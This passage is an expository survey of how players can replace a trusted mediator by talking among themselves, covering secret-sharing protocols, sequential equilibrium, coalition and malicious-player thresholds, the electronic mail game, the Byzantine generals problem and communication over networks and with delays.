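As long as one player picks at random, every value of $r$ is equally likely, as in Pat and Chris's lottery, but here nobody learns the result. Alice finds out her own advice and holds a single share of Bob's, from which she can infer nothing about it. A player who splits a false type in the first phase is in the same position as one who lies to a mediator, and no player gains from such a lie in a communication equilibrium.

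Authentication matters because Alice has to know which point on the line each share belongs to and count only one share per player. If Dave could also pass for Carol, he would control two of the four shares, and with luck he could make three shares agree on a false secret. An outsider who altered two messages could do the same, so the protocol also needs integrity. Privacy matters most in the third phase, because if Alice could read a share of Bob's advice on its way to him, she could combine it with her own share and learn what he was about to do.

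### From poker by telephone to four players

Economists and computer scientists worked towards this result separately. Bárány and Füredi (1983), in *Mental Poker with Three or More Players*, asked how people could deal cards fairly over the telephone. This is much like replacing a mediator, since each hand must be random and only its owner may see it. Bárány (1992), in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, proved that four or more players can replace the mediator in games without private information. Françoise Forges had already used his scheme in 1990 to extend the result to games with private information. According to Gerardi (2002), in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*, her players had to talk both before and after learning their types, but Gerardi later found that talking afterwards was enough.

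Computer scientists had the necessary tools by then. Abraham and colleagues point out that the 1988 work of Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson implies a stronger result than those of Bárány and Forges, although that work does not consider what the players want. Halpern (2008) remarks in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* that, until recently, computer scientists and game theorists had worked on the problem for over twenty years without interacting.

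In Bárány's protocol, two players send each message, so that the recipient can compare the two versions. If they differ, the recipient stops the conversation and reports the mismatch. The players then check the record, identify the cheater and hold that player to their minmax payoff. Gerardi credits Ben-Porath with noticing that the other players may not want to carry out the punishment, and that the recipient may not want to report the cheating.

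Ben-Porath (2003), in *Cheap talk in games with incomplete information*, uses a more credible punishment. If someone cheats, the players switch to a Nash equilibrium that is worse for everyone than the mediator's plan. They would carry out this threat because nobody has a reason to depart from a Nash equilibrium. In the drivers' game, the mixed equilibrium would work as the punishment. It gives each driver 14/3 instead of 36/7, and lowers Carol's and Dave's chances of winning their bets from 2/7 to 2/9. But no such punishment exists if the mediator's plan gives some player less than every Nash equilibrium does.

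Gerardi's protocol does without punishments. It uses codes, which he illustrates with three players. Suppose player 3 has to learn her own action in a randomly drawn action profile, and nobody may learn more than that:

- Player 1 secretly shuffles the list of profiles and gives each profile a code name.
- Player 1 tells player 2 which code name stands at each place in the shuffled list, but not what the names mean.
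- Player 2 picks a place at random and passes the code name there to player 3.
- Player 1 gives player 3 a code book that translates each code name into player 3's action.

Player 3 now knows what to do. Player 1 does not know which profile player 2 picked, and player 2 does not know what the code name means. But player 2 could pass on the wrong name. In Gerardi's full protocol, therefore, three players send each message and the recipient follows the majority, so a player who lies alone cannot change what the recipient does. Gerardi's proof requires five players.

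Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern combined the two lines of work in 2006 and extended them to coalitions. They showed that $n>3k$ players can replace a mediator when up to $k$ of them might deviate together. This left a gap for players who act alone, because four were enough for a Nash equilibrium but Gerardi had needed five for a stricter kind that also requires sensible behaviour after someone has cheated.

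### What players do after something has gone wrong

The stricter kind of equilibrium, sequential equilibrium, rules out empty threats. It requires players to act in their own interest in every situation, even one that should never arise, given what they believe about how it arose. Those beliefs must be ones players could reach if everybody made very rare mistakes.

A situation like this arises in the protocol when a player receives a message that nobody should have sent. Suppose four players each name a number from 1 to 4. Each player gets 0 if the group names at least three different numbers, and 1 otherwise. A mediator hands out the four numbers in random order. Nobody can gain by disobeying alone, because the other three still name different numbers. But suppose Alice is following the protocol and receives nonsense from Bob. Someone has cheated, and Carol and Dave may have ended up with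 the same number. If Alice could guess that number, she might do better to name it than to follow the advice she was given.

Geffner and Halpern solve this problem by assigning Alice what they call "paranoid" beliefs. She thinks that the others have lied only to her and that the lies are random and uninformative. She therefore expects the other three to finish the computation correctly and send her the shares of her advice. Nothing she says can change what they will do, so she has no reason to deviate.

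Deriving these beliefs from rare mistakes takes some care. Suppose every message has the same tiny probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, and Alice receives three strange messages in round 3. The probability of three separate lies to her is about $\varepsilon^3$. But a single false message from Bob to Carol in round 1 could have spread, so that all three players sent Alice the strange messages in good faith. Alice would think this far more likely, since its probability is about $\varepsilon$.

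Geffner and Halpern therefore make early mistakes much rarer than late ones. With four players, a message in round $t$ is wrong with probability $m^{-1/8^t}$, where $m$ is large. One mistake in round 1 has probability $m^{-64/512}$, and three in round 3 have probability $m^{-3/512}$. As $m$ grows, the single early mistake becomes arbitrarily less likely than the three late ones, so Alice concludes that the others have just lied to her.

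The definition of sequential equilibrium permits these beliefs, but real people might not hold them. Suppose Carol has bet on Alice and sends her share of Bob's advice to Alice. Alice could combine it with her own share to learn what Bob was going to do. If the plan was for both drivers to swerve, Alice would gain by going straight, and Carol would win her bet. In the equilibrium, Alice takes Carol's message for a random number and ignores it, but anyone who knew about the bet would have good reason to take it seriously. The four-player theorem covers only players who deviate alone, and protection against pairs who deviate together requires at least seven players.

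Laclau, Vida and Āzacis (2024), in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*, also reach the stricter equilibrium with four players, and their beliefs are easier to accept. Their players run eleven versions of Bárány's protocol at once:

- There is one main version, which they use if nobody has tampered with it.
- In each of six versions, a different pair of players never communicate directly.
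- In each of the other four, a different player sends nothing.

If the main version shows signs of tampering, the players use one of the other six that shows none. If all seven show tampering, the players report everything they sent and received in them. A cheat who reports truthfully is easy to identify. One who lies again will contradict at least two honest players, because if only one pair disagreed, the version in which that pair never communicated would show no tampering. Honest players never contradict each other, so the group can identify the cheat and use the version in which that player was silent. This method requires the players to believe only that one person cheated before the reports.

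For games with private information, Gerardi also assumes that every combination of types has a positive probability. He shows that without this assumption, players who must act sensibly in every situation cannot reach some communication equilibria, even with a mediator. Geffner and Halpern state their theorem without the assumption, but their claim that talk can reach every communication equilibrium is safest for games that satisfy it.

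### Coalitions and smaller groups

Halpern gives a game that shows why coalitions matter. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, everyone gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. In all other cases, everyone gets nothing. All choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any pair can gain by switching to 1 together.

An equilibrium is $k$-resilient if no coalition of up to $k$ players gains by deviating together. Usually a coalition counts as gaining only if every member does better. In a stronger version, one member doing better is enough, which suits cases where one person controls several participants, such as hijacked computers in a network. Geffner and Halpern's threshold of $n>3k$ applies to both versions.

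Abraham and colleagues also let the members of a coalition talk among themselves, because such talk can make a deviation worthwhile. In one example, a player can pass and get 1, or guess someone else's private bit and get 5 if right and −5 if wrong. A blind guess averages 0, which is less than passing, but a guess is worth 5 if the other player reveals the bit.

Smaller groups can sometimes replace the mediator with additional help, such as a punishment strategy or a broadcast channel. A punishment strategy is a way for the other players to leave up to $k$ deviators worse off than in the equilibrium, whatever the deviators do. A broadcast channel guarantees that everyone receives the same announcement. In the table, "approximately" means that no coalition can gain more than a small amount by deviating, and the players can make that amount as small as they like.

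| Help besides private channels | Players needed | If $k=1$ | If $k=2$ | What talk achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $n>3k$ | 4 | 7 | The mediator's outcome, in a fixed number of rounds |
| Punishment strategy | $n>2k$ | 3 | 5 | The mediator's outcome, with no fixed last round |
| Broadcast channel | $n>2k$ | 3 | 5 | The mediator's outcome, approximately |
| Cryptography | $n>k$ | 2 | 3 | The mediator's outcome, approximately |

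Abraham and colleagues prove that these thresholds are the lowest that work for every game. For example, in one three-player game, talk without extra help cannot even approximate what the mediator achieves. Some games may need fewer players than the thresholds require.

Four or more players can use the same protocol whatever their payoffs are, as long as the mediator's plan is an equilibrium. Three players may have to adapt their protocol to the payoffs, because they must know how severe a punishment would be and how much a player could gain by cheating.

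Unlike Ben-Porath's punishment, the one in the table doesn't have to be an equilibrium, so the players might not want to carry it out. The 2006 result for three players therefore guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. Geffner and Halpern say it is an open question whether the result extends to sequential equilibrium.

### Why three players cannot have a fixed last round

Three players can detect a false share but cannot correct it, so they rely on the threat of punishment to deter lying. The threat works only while the liar still needs something from the others. Abraham and colleagues use a game about a secret bit to show that, with three players, a conversation with a fixed last round cannot always replace a mediator.

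The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each player has one share of it, and any two shares reveal it. After talking, each player names a bit. If all three are right, they get 1 each. A player who is wrong gets −3, and one who is right when somebody else is wrong gets 2. A mediator could collect the shares and tell everyone the answer. The players also have a punishment strategy, which is to name 0 whatever they know. If the others do this, a player who does not know the bit can expect at most −0.5.

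Suppose the conversation always ends by a certain round. Then there is a first round after which all three players are sure to know the bit. Just before that round, there is some chance that one player, say Alice, has seen nothing that rules out either value. If from then on Bob talks as if the bit were 0 and Carol as if it were 1, Alice cannot tell which of them is pretending, so for at least one of the two values she will sometimes be wrong.

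If that value is 0, Carol can gain by pretending that the bit is 1. She still receives the others' messages in that round, so she learns the bit and names it correctly. She gets 1 if the others are right and 2 if Alice is wrong. If the value is 1, Bob can gain in the same way. The others cannot deter this by threatening punishment, because the cheat already has all the information they could withhold.

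A random ending can restore the threat. Suppose the players exchange genuine shares in each round with probability $q$ and dummy shares otherwise, and find out which they were only afterwards. A player who lies in a genuine round gains at most 1, by getting 2 instead of 1. A player who lies in a dummy round alerts the others while she still doesn't know the bit, and the punishment costs her at least 1.5. Lying therefore does not pay if

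$$q<1.5\,(1-q), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q<\tfrac35.$$

Vida and Forges use a similar device for two players who receive private signals before they talk. The players exchange useful information in only one round, and they learn which round it was only after it is over. The 2006 three-player protocol of Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern also has no fixed last round, but its average length does not depend on the payoffs.

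Ben-Porath's protocol had a fixed number of rounds, so it cannot work for three players in general. But three players can reach the outcomes he described, at least as Nash equilibria, with a protocol of random length. He later posted a *Correction to "Cheap talk"*, and Geffner and Halpern report that a small change to his proof makes it valid for four or more players.

### Odds that are not fractions

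Geffner and Halpern's protocol draws from a finite set of equally likely numbers, so it can produce only probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers. A mediator could also implement the correlated equilibrium in which both drivers swerve with probability $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.414, and the other two outcomes are equally likely. The protocol cannot match this exactly, but the restriction hardly matters in practice, because the players could use 41/99 instead, which differs by less than 0.0001.

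To produce irrational probabilities exactly, Geffner and Halpern adopt a method of Gerardi's and allow messages with infinitely many digits. Each player announces a random number between 0 and 1. The players add these numbers, keep the part after the decimal point, and use it to choose among several equilibrium plans that use only rational probabilities. For example, to get one outcome with probability $\sqrt2/2$ (about 0.707) and another the rest of the time, they can follow a plan with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 about 91.4% of the time, and a plan with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 otherwise.

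Wang (2025), in *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator*, objects that the players then know which plan they are following, so their expected payoffs change before they receive their advice. With a mediator, they would learn only the advice. Wang proposes a protocol for five or more players that avoids this:

- Players 1, 2 and 3 break the desired odds down into many sets of fractional odds, which need not be equilibria themselves. They assign each set to parts of the interval from 0 to 1 and put the resulting advice into code.
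- All the players contribute to two random draws, but only players 4 and 5 learn the results.
- Players 4 and 5 look up the coded advice for these results and pass it on. They cannot read it, and the recipients can decode only their own.

Wang concludes that players can reach every correlated equilibrium and every communication equilibrium in this way, whether or not the probabilities are rational numbers. The objection to Gerardi's method is not serious if only the final probabilities matter. Each plan in his mixture is an equilibrium, so the players will follow it even when they know which plan was chosen. Wang's protocol still requires the players to choose and send real numbers between 0 and 1, and it guarantees only a Nash equilibrium.

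Players can avoid infinitely long messages if the conversation has no fixed last round. In the example with the two plans, they could toss a fair coin together by the odd-or-even method and treat each toss as the next binary digit of a random number. They stop as soon as the digits show whether the number will be above or below the required probability, 0.914.... Each toss has a 1/2 chance of being the last, so they need two tosses on average, but no fixed number is always enough.

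## Forged, altered, lost and delayed messages: what breaks without the assumptions

Alice could work out her advice from the others' shares because she knew who had sent each one, and because the honest players' shares arrived unaltered and on time. Much simpler agreements also depend on these guarantees.

### A message in someone else's name

Suppose Susan and Roberto each get 1 if they meet at one of two equally good restaurants and 0 if they don't. Neither restaurant is the obvious choice, so without a message they would guess and meet half the time. Susan picks one at random and sends Roberto its name. An outsider, Olga, wants them to miss each other. With probability $f$, she can intercept the message, read it and send a different one in Susan's name.

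If $f$ is at most 1/2, Olga replaces every message she intercepts with the name of the wrong eatery. Roberto knows this might have happened, but the message he gets is still right with probability $1-f$, so he does best to follow it. If Olga can intercept 20% of messages, for example, they meet 80% of the time.

If she can intercept 80%, she has to be more restrained. If she reversed them all, Roberto would go to the eatery that the message did not name and would meet Susan 80% of the time. Olga does best to reverse five in every eight of the messages she intercepts. Half of all messages are then false, and Roberto might as well toss a coin. The chance of a meeting is therefore

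$$\max\left(1-f,\ \tfrac12\right),$$

and talk is worthless once a forger can intercept half of the messages.

Random errors do less harm. If, with probability $f$, the channel replaced the message with a randomly chosen name, Susan and Roberto would still meet with probability $1-f/2$. Unlike the engineer and the manager, they have no conflict of interest, so any error hurts them.

Susan and Roberto could limit the damage with a secret code, which would stop Olga from impersonating Susan but not from blocking her messages. Suppose they agreed earlier that "swordfish" would stand for one restaurant and "sauerkraut" for the other. If Olga intercepts "swordfish", she doesn't know which restaurant it means or what the other code word is. She can only replace it with nonsense, which Roberto recognises as a forgery. He then has to guess, and they again meet with probability $1-f/2$.

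### Changing a word in the lottery

Suppose Pat and Chris hold their odd-or-even lottery on a web page that compares the two words and shows only whether they match. If Pat can change Chris's entry before the comparison, she can make the words match every time, so they both always go to the opera. She then gets 2 instead of an average of 1.5, and Chris gets 1.

Chris still goes to the opera, because he expects to find Pat there. He cannot detect the cheating from a single evening, since a fair lottery also sends them to the opera half the time. Even if he found out, he might keep playing, because his payoff of 1 is as much as he could expect from a long negotiation of the kind Farrell analysed.

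This kind of cheating works only if Chris can't see the words. If the page displayed them, he would notice that his "odd" had become "even". If he and Pat sent each other their words directly, Pat would gain nothing by altering Chris's word, because Chris would still go by what he had said. If an outsider altered one word in a direct exchange, Chris and Pat would reach opposite conclusions about the result and always miss each other.

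Pat and Chris could check for tampering by repeating back what they heard. But someone could also alter or block the reply, so they might want to confirm the reply too.

### Confirmations that may get lost

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that confirmations can fail to solve this problem however many of them arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives a version with numbers. Lizzi and Joanna each choose A or B. With probability 0.51 they are in state 1, where A is the better choice for each of them whatever the other does, and both get 2 if both choose it. Otherwise they are in state 2, with these payoffs for each player:

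| In state 2 | The other chooses A | The other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0 | 0 |
| Choose B | −4 | 2 |

Only Lizzi learns the state. If it is state 2, her computer automatically sends Joanna a message. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until one gets lost. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent. Suppose each message gets lost with probability 0.01, so the computers send 100 messages on average.

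Both would like to choose B in state 2, and B is worth the risk to a player who is at least two-thirds sure that the other will choose it. Yet in the only equilibrium, both always choose A. The proof goes up one message at a time:

- If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, she knows they are in state 1 and chooses A.
- If Joanna's computer has received nothing, they are in state 1 with probability $0.51/(0.51+0.0049)$, or about 99%. She also chooses A.
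- Suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, which has probability 0.01, or the confirmation did, which has probability $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$. The chance that her own message got lost is therefore about 50.25%. In that case Joanna has received nothing and chooses A. Even if Joanna would choose B otherwise, B is worth only $-4(0.5025)+2(0.4975)\approx-1.01$ to Lizzi, so she chooses A.
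- Suppose Joanna's computer has confirmed the first message and heard nothing more. Either her confirmation got lost, in which case Lizzi chooses A, or Lizzi's next message did. The probabilities are the same as before, so Joanna chooses A.

The argument continues in the same way for any number of messages. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a message gets lost, a player still waiting for a reply thinks that her own last message got lost with probability

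$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon},$$

which is always more than 1/2. It does not depend on how many messages arrived earlier. After 50 confirmations, Lizzi knows that Joanna knows that Lizzi knows, and so on for many steps, that they are in state 2. She still chooses A, because the number of steps is finite. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Rubinstein's point is that even a great many of these steps can leave players in a very different position from common knowledge.

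### How to avoid the trap

Lizzi and Joanna would do better with fewer messages. Suppose Lizzi's computer sends a single message and Joanna's cannot reply. There is then an equilibrium in which Lizzi chooses B whenever they are in state 2, and Joanna chooses B if the message arrives and A if it does not. Joanna gets the message 99% of the time, so B gives Lizzi an expected payoff of $0.99\times2-0.01\times4=1.94$ in state 2.

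If the computers stop after at most $N$ messages, the argument above applies to every player still waiting for a reply, but not to the player who sends the last permitted message, because she isn't expecting one. In the best equilibrium, the players therefore both choose B in state 2 only if all $N$ messages arrive.

| Messages allowed | Chance that both choose B in state 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
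| 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| No limit | 0% |

Rubinstein's players cannot limit the messages, because their computers reply automatically. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, let players decide whether to send messages and charged them for doing so. In one equilibrium, the informed player sends a single message and the two coordinate whenever it arrives. In another, the players ignore messages. Failure to coordinate is therefore still possible but no longer inevitable. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion holds with more realistic timing and in larger groups that never all meet at once, and that it may also hold when players choose whether to communicate.

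The argument also depends on the payoffs. If a player lost less by choosing B alone than the 2 she would gain if both chose it, a chance of just over one half that her last message failed to arrive would not always deter her from choosing B. With a loss of 1 instead of 4, B would be worth about 0.5 to a player who expected the other to choose B if the message had arrived, and the argument would fail at the third step.

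People may also not follow the argument far enough for it to matter. Someone who works through only the first few steps will conclude that A is right after one or two confirmations but see no reason to avoid B after twenty. If Lizzi and Joanna reasoned only one or two steps ahead, like most of Cai and Wang's senders, and chose B once five messages had arrived, they would coordinate about 95% of the time. Experience might make them more cautious, though, as it seems to have done in the Manchester stag hunt.

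### What someone else was told

Even if every message arrives on time and unaltered from a known sender, players may be unable to agree on what a third person said. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends several lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he gave.

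Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three may be a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant 2 tells him, "He told me to retreat." There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and ordered both to attack, and lieutenant 2 is lying. Lieutenant 1 must then attack.
- The commander is a traitor who gave them different orders, and lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

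Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, if lieutenant 2 receives the order "retreat", he must retreat, whatever lieutenant 1 tells him. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat. Further discussion does not help, because a traitor can keep lying consistently. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one are often wrong in this field, but they cite a rigorous proof of the result.

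Approximate agreement is no easier than exact agreement. Suppose the order is a time of attack, and the lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of each other. A commander could use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat", so a method for agreeing on approximate times would also solve the original problem.

A third lieutenant makes agreement possible. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true orders and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three orders, so they reach the same conclusion. With $m$ possible traitors, there must be more than $3m$ generals in total, the same threshold as for replacing a mediator without outside help.

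Signed messages remove the threshold, because a lieutenant can show the others the commander's order instead of just reporting it. If the commander is loyal, a treacherous lieutenant 2 cannot forge a signed order to retreat. If the commander has signed contradictory orders, the lieutenants show them to each other, realise he is a traitor, and follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues prove that, with signatures, loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

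### Players who cause harm for no known reason

Limits on agreement in the generals' problem do not automatically apply to games, because a traitor tries to prevent agreement, while a player deviates only if doing so raises their payoff. Abraham and colleagues connect the two settings by constructing games whose payoffs make cheating worthwhile exactly when the honest players cannot reach agreement.

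They also allow for malicious players, whose payoffs the others don't know. A malicious player may be spiteful, confused or using a faulty computer, or may want something that nobody has thought of. Halpern illustrates the danger with a group of negotiators. If everyone stays at the table, each gets 2. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and those who remain then get 0. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, so the equilibrium is resilient. But if a single negotiator walks out for no apparent reason, the payoff to each of the others falls from 2 to 0.

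An equilibrium is $t$-immune if no set of up to $t$ players can make the rest worse off by deviating. It is $(k,t)$-robust if it is $t$-immune and no coalition of up to $k$ players with known payoffs gains by deviating, even with help from up to $t$ malicious players. The negotiators' equilibrium is not even 1-immune. When a mediator can achieve a robust equilibrium, the number of players needed to reproduce it by talking depends on $k$ and $t$.

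| Help besides private channels | Players needed | $k=1$, no malicious player | $k=1$, one malicious player |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $n>3k+3t$ | 4 | 7 |
| Punishment strategy | $n>2k+3t$ | 3 | 6 |
| Broadcast channel | $n>2k+2t$ | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography | $n>k+3t$ | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | $n>k+t$ | 2 | 3 |

As before, the results in the last three rows allow deviators a small gain. A public-key infrastructure is a trusted record of which key belongs to which player, set up before the talk begins. Without it, cryptography is not enough for four players if one of them may be malicious.

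Suppose Alice has a private bit and must tell Bob, Carol and Dave what it is. A mediator could pass it on. Without one, Alice and Bob could conspire to tell Carol that the bit is 1 and Dave that it is 0. When Carol and Dave compare what they were told, Carol has to consider that Alice may be honest and Dave malicious, in which case she should choose 1. Dave has the same worry about Carol and should choose 0.

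Signatures cannot solve this without a trusted record of keys. Carol could show Dave a "1" signed by Alice, but Dave could not tell whether the key was Alice's or one that Carol had made up. A malicious Carol could invent an entire conversation with an imaginary Alice and sign both sides of it.

In the game that Abraham and colleagues construct, each player gets 1 if they all relay and use Alice's true bit, but conspirators can win a large prize by making the others disagree. Players may also say "pass", which is safer than guessing. Even so, any method of talking fails at least one time in six, either because one malicious player stops the others from learning an honest Alice's bit or because Alice and a partner create disagreement. If the prize is more than 6, succeeding one time in six on average is worth more to the conspirators than the 1 they get for honesty.

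Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that with a key infrastructure, the players still have to trust whoever keeps the record of keys, instead of a mediator. They think this may still be better for players on the internet, where groups form and change too quickly to find a mediator they all trust. The players could do without the record if they first had a trusted way to announce their keys to everyone.

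### Talking through other people

Most protocols for replacing a mediator assume that every pair of players has a direct channel. In a large organisation, many people can reach each other only through intermediaries, who may have reasons to change what they pass on. Renault, Renou and Tomala (2014), in *Secure message transmission on directed networks*, give an extreme example in which a sender and receiver have identical interests and every intermediary has the opposite ones. The sender and receiver would communicate perfectly if they could talk directly, but any intermediary who can disrupt their communication will do so.

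Suppose at most one intermediary is hostile. If the sender uses two separate routes and the receiver gets two different messages, he cannot tell which is right. With three routes, he can follow the majority. To keep the message secret as well, the sender can split it into shares, as Alice and the others did with their random numbers. In networks of separate routes, guarding against $k$ hostile intermediaries takes $3k+1$ routes if only the sender can send messages, and $2k+1$ if the receiver can reply. According to *Probabilistic reliability and privacy of communication using multicast in general neighbor networks*, players who share private authentication keys need fewer connections.

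Renault and colleagues study more general networks, where some links work in only one direction. A link that points the wrong way can still help to keep a secret. Suppose Susan can reach Roberto only through Yvonne, while Xavier can send messages to both Susan and Roberto but cannot receive any from Susan. Susan wants to tell Roberto a private bit:

1. Xavier picks 0 or 1 at random and sends it to Susan and Roberto.
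2. Susan sends Roberto a 0 through Yvonne if her bit is the same as Xavier's, and a 1 if it is different.
3. Roberto compares this with Xavier's bit and works out Susan's.

Yvonne sees only whether two bits match and knows neither of them. Xavier knows only his own bit. For secrecy, Renault and colleagues require a route that can carry messages from the sender to the receiver. They also require that, for every group of players who might be curious, a chain of links connects the sender and receiver without passing through that group. The links in this chain may point in either direction. Here one chain passes through Xavier and another through Yvonne, so either player can be avoided.

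This arrangement protects Susan's bit only from people who try to learn it without altering any messages. If Yvonne changed the message, Roberto would get the wrong bit. To prevent that too, the network must still meet the conditions for secrecy after any group that might be hostile is removed, and everyone left must have a route to the receiver.

Laclau, Renou and Venel (2020) find in *Robust Communication on Networks* that two separate routes are enough under different assumptions. In their model, players can hold group meetings in which everyone present knows what the others have heard. At most one intermediary misbehaves in each round, but which one can change between rounds.

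That last possibility defeats a simple majority vote even with three routes. Suppose each route has two intermediaries and the sender's message is "yes". In the first round, an intermediary on route 1 changes it to "no". In the second, an intermediary on route 2 changes it to "maybe". The receiver gets "no", "maybe" and "yes". He would get the same three answers if the true message were "no" and intermediaries had changed it to "yes" on route 3 in the first round and to "maybe" on route 2 in the second. Five routes would be enough for a majority vote. With only two routes, Laclau and colleagues need a much longer procedure, which takes 28 rounds and more than a hundred meetings in their example.

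A sender and receiver can achieve more by talking through the two routes than by talking directly. Laclau and colleagues prove that this indirect talk can reach every outcome a mediator could achieve. If an engineer always wants \$200,000 too much, for example, no finite direct conversation does as well as the best mediator. But a manager who heard from her only through two separate chains of colleagues could get the mediator's result, whatever the colleagues wanted.

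Laclau and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain the value of matrix organisations, in which an employee reports to several independent managers. They don't claim that companies adopted this structure for that reason. Few companies would probably follow the procedure literally, because it requires so many meetings.

### Silence or a slow message

Without synchronous rounds, players can no longer draw conclusions from silence. In an asynchronous system, every message eventually arrives, but nobody knows when, so players cannot tell whether a silent player has sent nothing or has sent a message that is still on its way.

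Players can exploit this by waiting. If Pat can delay her word until she has read Chris's, she wins the lottery every time. If Chris also waits, the lottery never takes place, and neither can prove that the other is stalling. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* gives the example of an online auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the two highest bids are \$100 and \$60. A seller who sees them arrive can add a fake bid of \$99 and collect \$99 instead of \$60. If all bids arrived at once, the seller would have to guess how high to go and might outbid the highest real bidder.

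Delay also makes lies harder to correct. When Alice recovered her advice from four shares, she ignored Dave's false share because the other three agreed. Now suppose Bob's share is slow. Alice cannot wait for all four shares, because a cheat might never send one, so she has to be able to decide with three. But if those are her own, Carol's and a false one from Dave, she has only two true shares and cannot tell whether Carol or Dave has lied.

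With a fifth player, she can wait for four shares. At most one of them is false, so at least three agree. In general, a player can count on only $n-k$ shares arriving, since up to $k$ cheats may stay silent. But the missing shares may belong to honest players who are merely slow, and $k$ of the shares that arrive may be false. That leaves $n-2k$ true shares. Alice needs $2k+1$ true shares to be sure of the secret, so

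$$n-2k\ge2k+1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n>4k.$$

With synchronous rounds, the requirement was $n>3k$. Geffner and Halpern prove that without them, more than $4k$ players are always enough, even for sequential equilibrium. With fewer players, talk cannot replace the mediator in some games.

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, had already shown that $n>4k$ is enough for Nash equilibrium, or $n>4k+4t$ with up to $t$ malicious players. They require that no deviation benefit those who make it, whatever the pattern of delays, as long as every message eventually arrives and every player gets a turn. They do not assign probabilities to the delays because it is hard to say what these should be. Delays can also affect the outcome with a mediator, so they compare the full range of outcomes possible under different delays with a mediator to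 the range possible with talk.

If the players accept a small chance of error and a small possible gain from cheating, the requirement falls to $n>3k+3t$, the same as with synchronous rounds. A punishment strategy can reduce it further. The table below assumes that no player is malicious.

| | Synchronous rounds | Delays, exact result | Delays, small error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment strategy | $n>3k$ | $n>4k$ | $n>3k$ |
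| Punishment strategy | $n>2k$ | $n>3k$ | $n>2k$ |

Punishing a silent player is hard when others cannot be sure that the silence is deliberate. If Alice waits forever for a message from Dave, she never chooses an action in the underlying game, so she cannot punish him there. Abraham and colleagues consider two ways to deal with endless talk. In one, players leave instructions, as in a will, for what to do if the talk never ends. Alice can then instruct an executor to carry out the punishment, which gives Dave a reason to send his message. In the other, the rules of the game assign a default action to anyone who has not chosen. The punishment strategy then helps only if it consists of the default actions.
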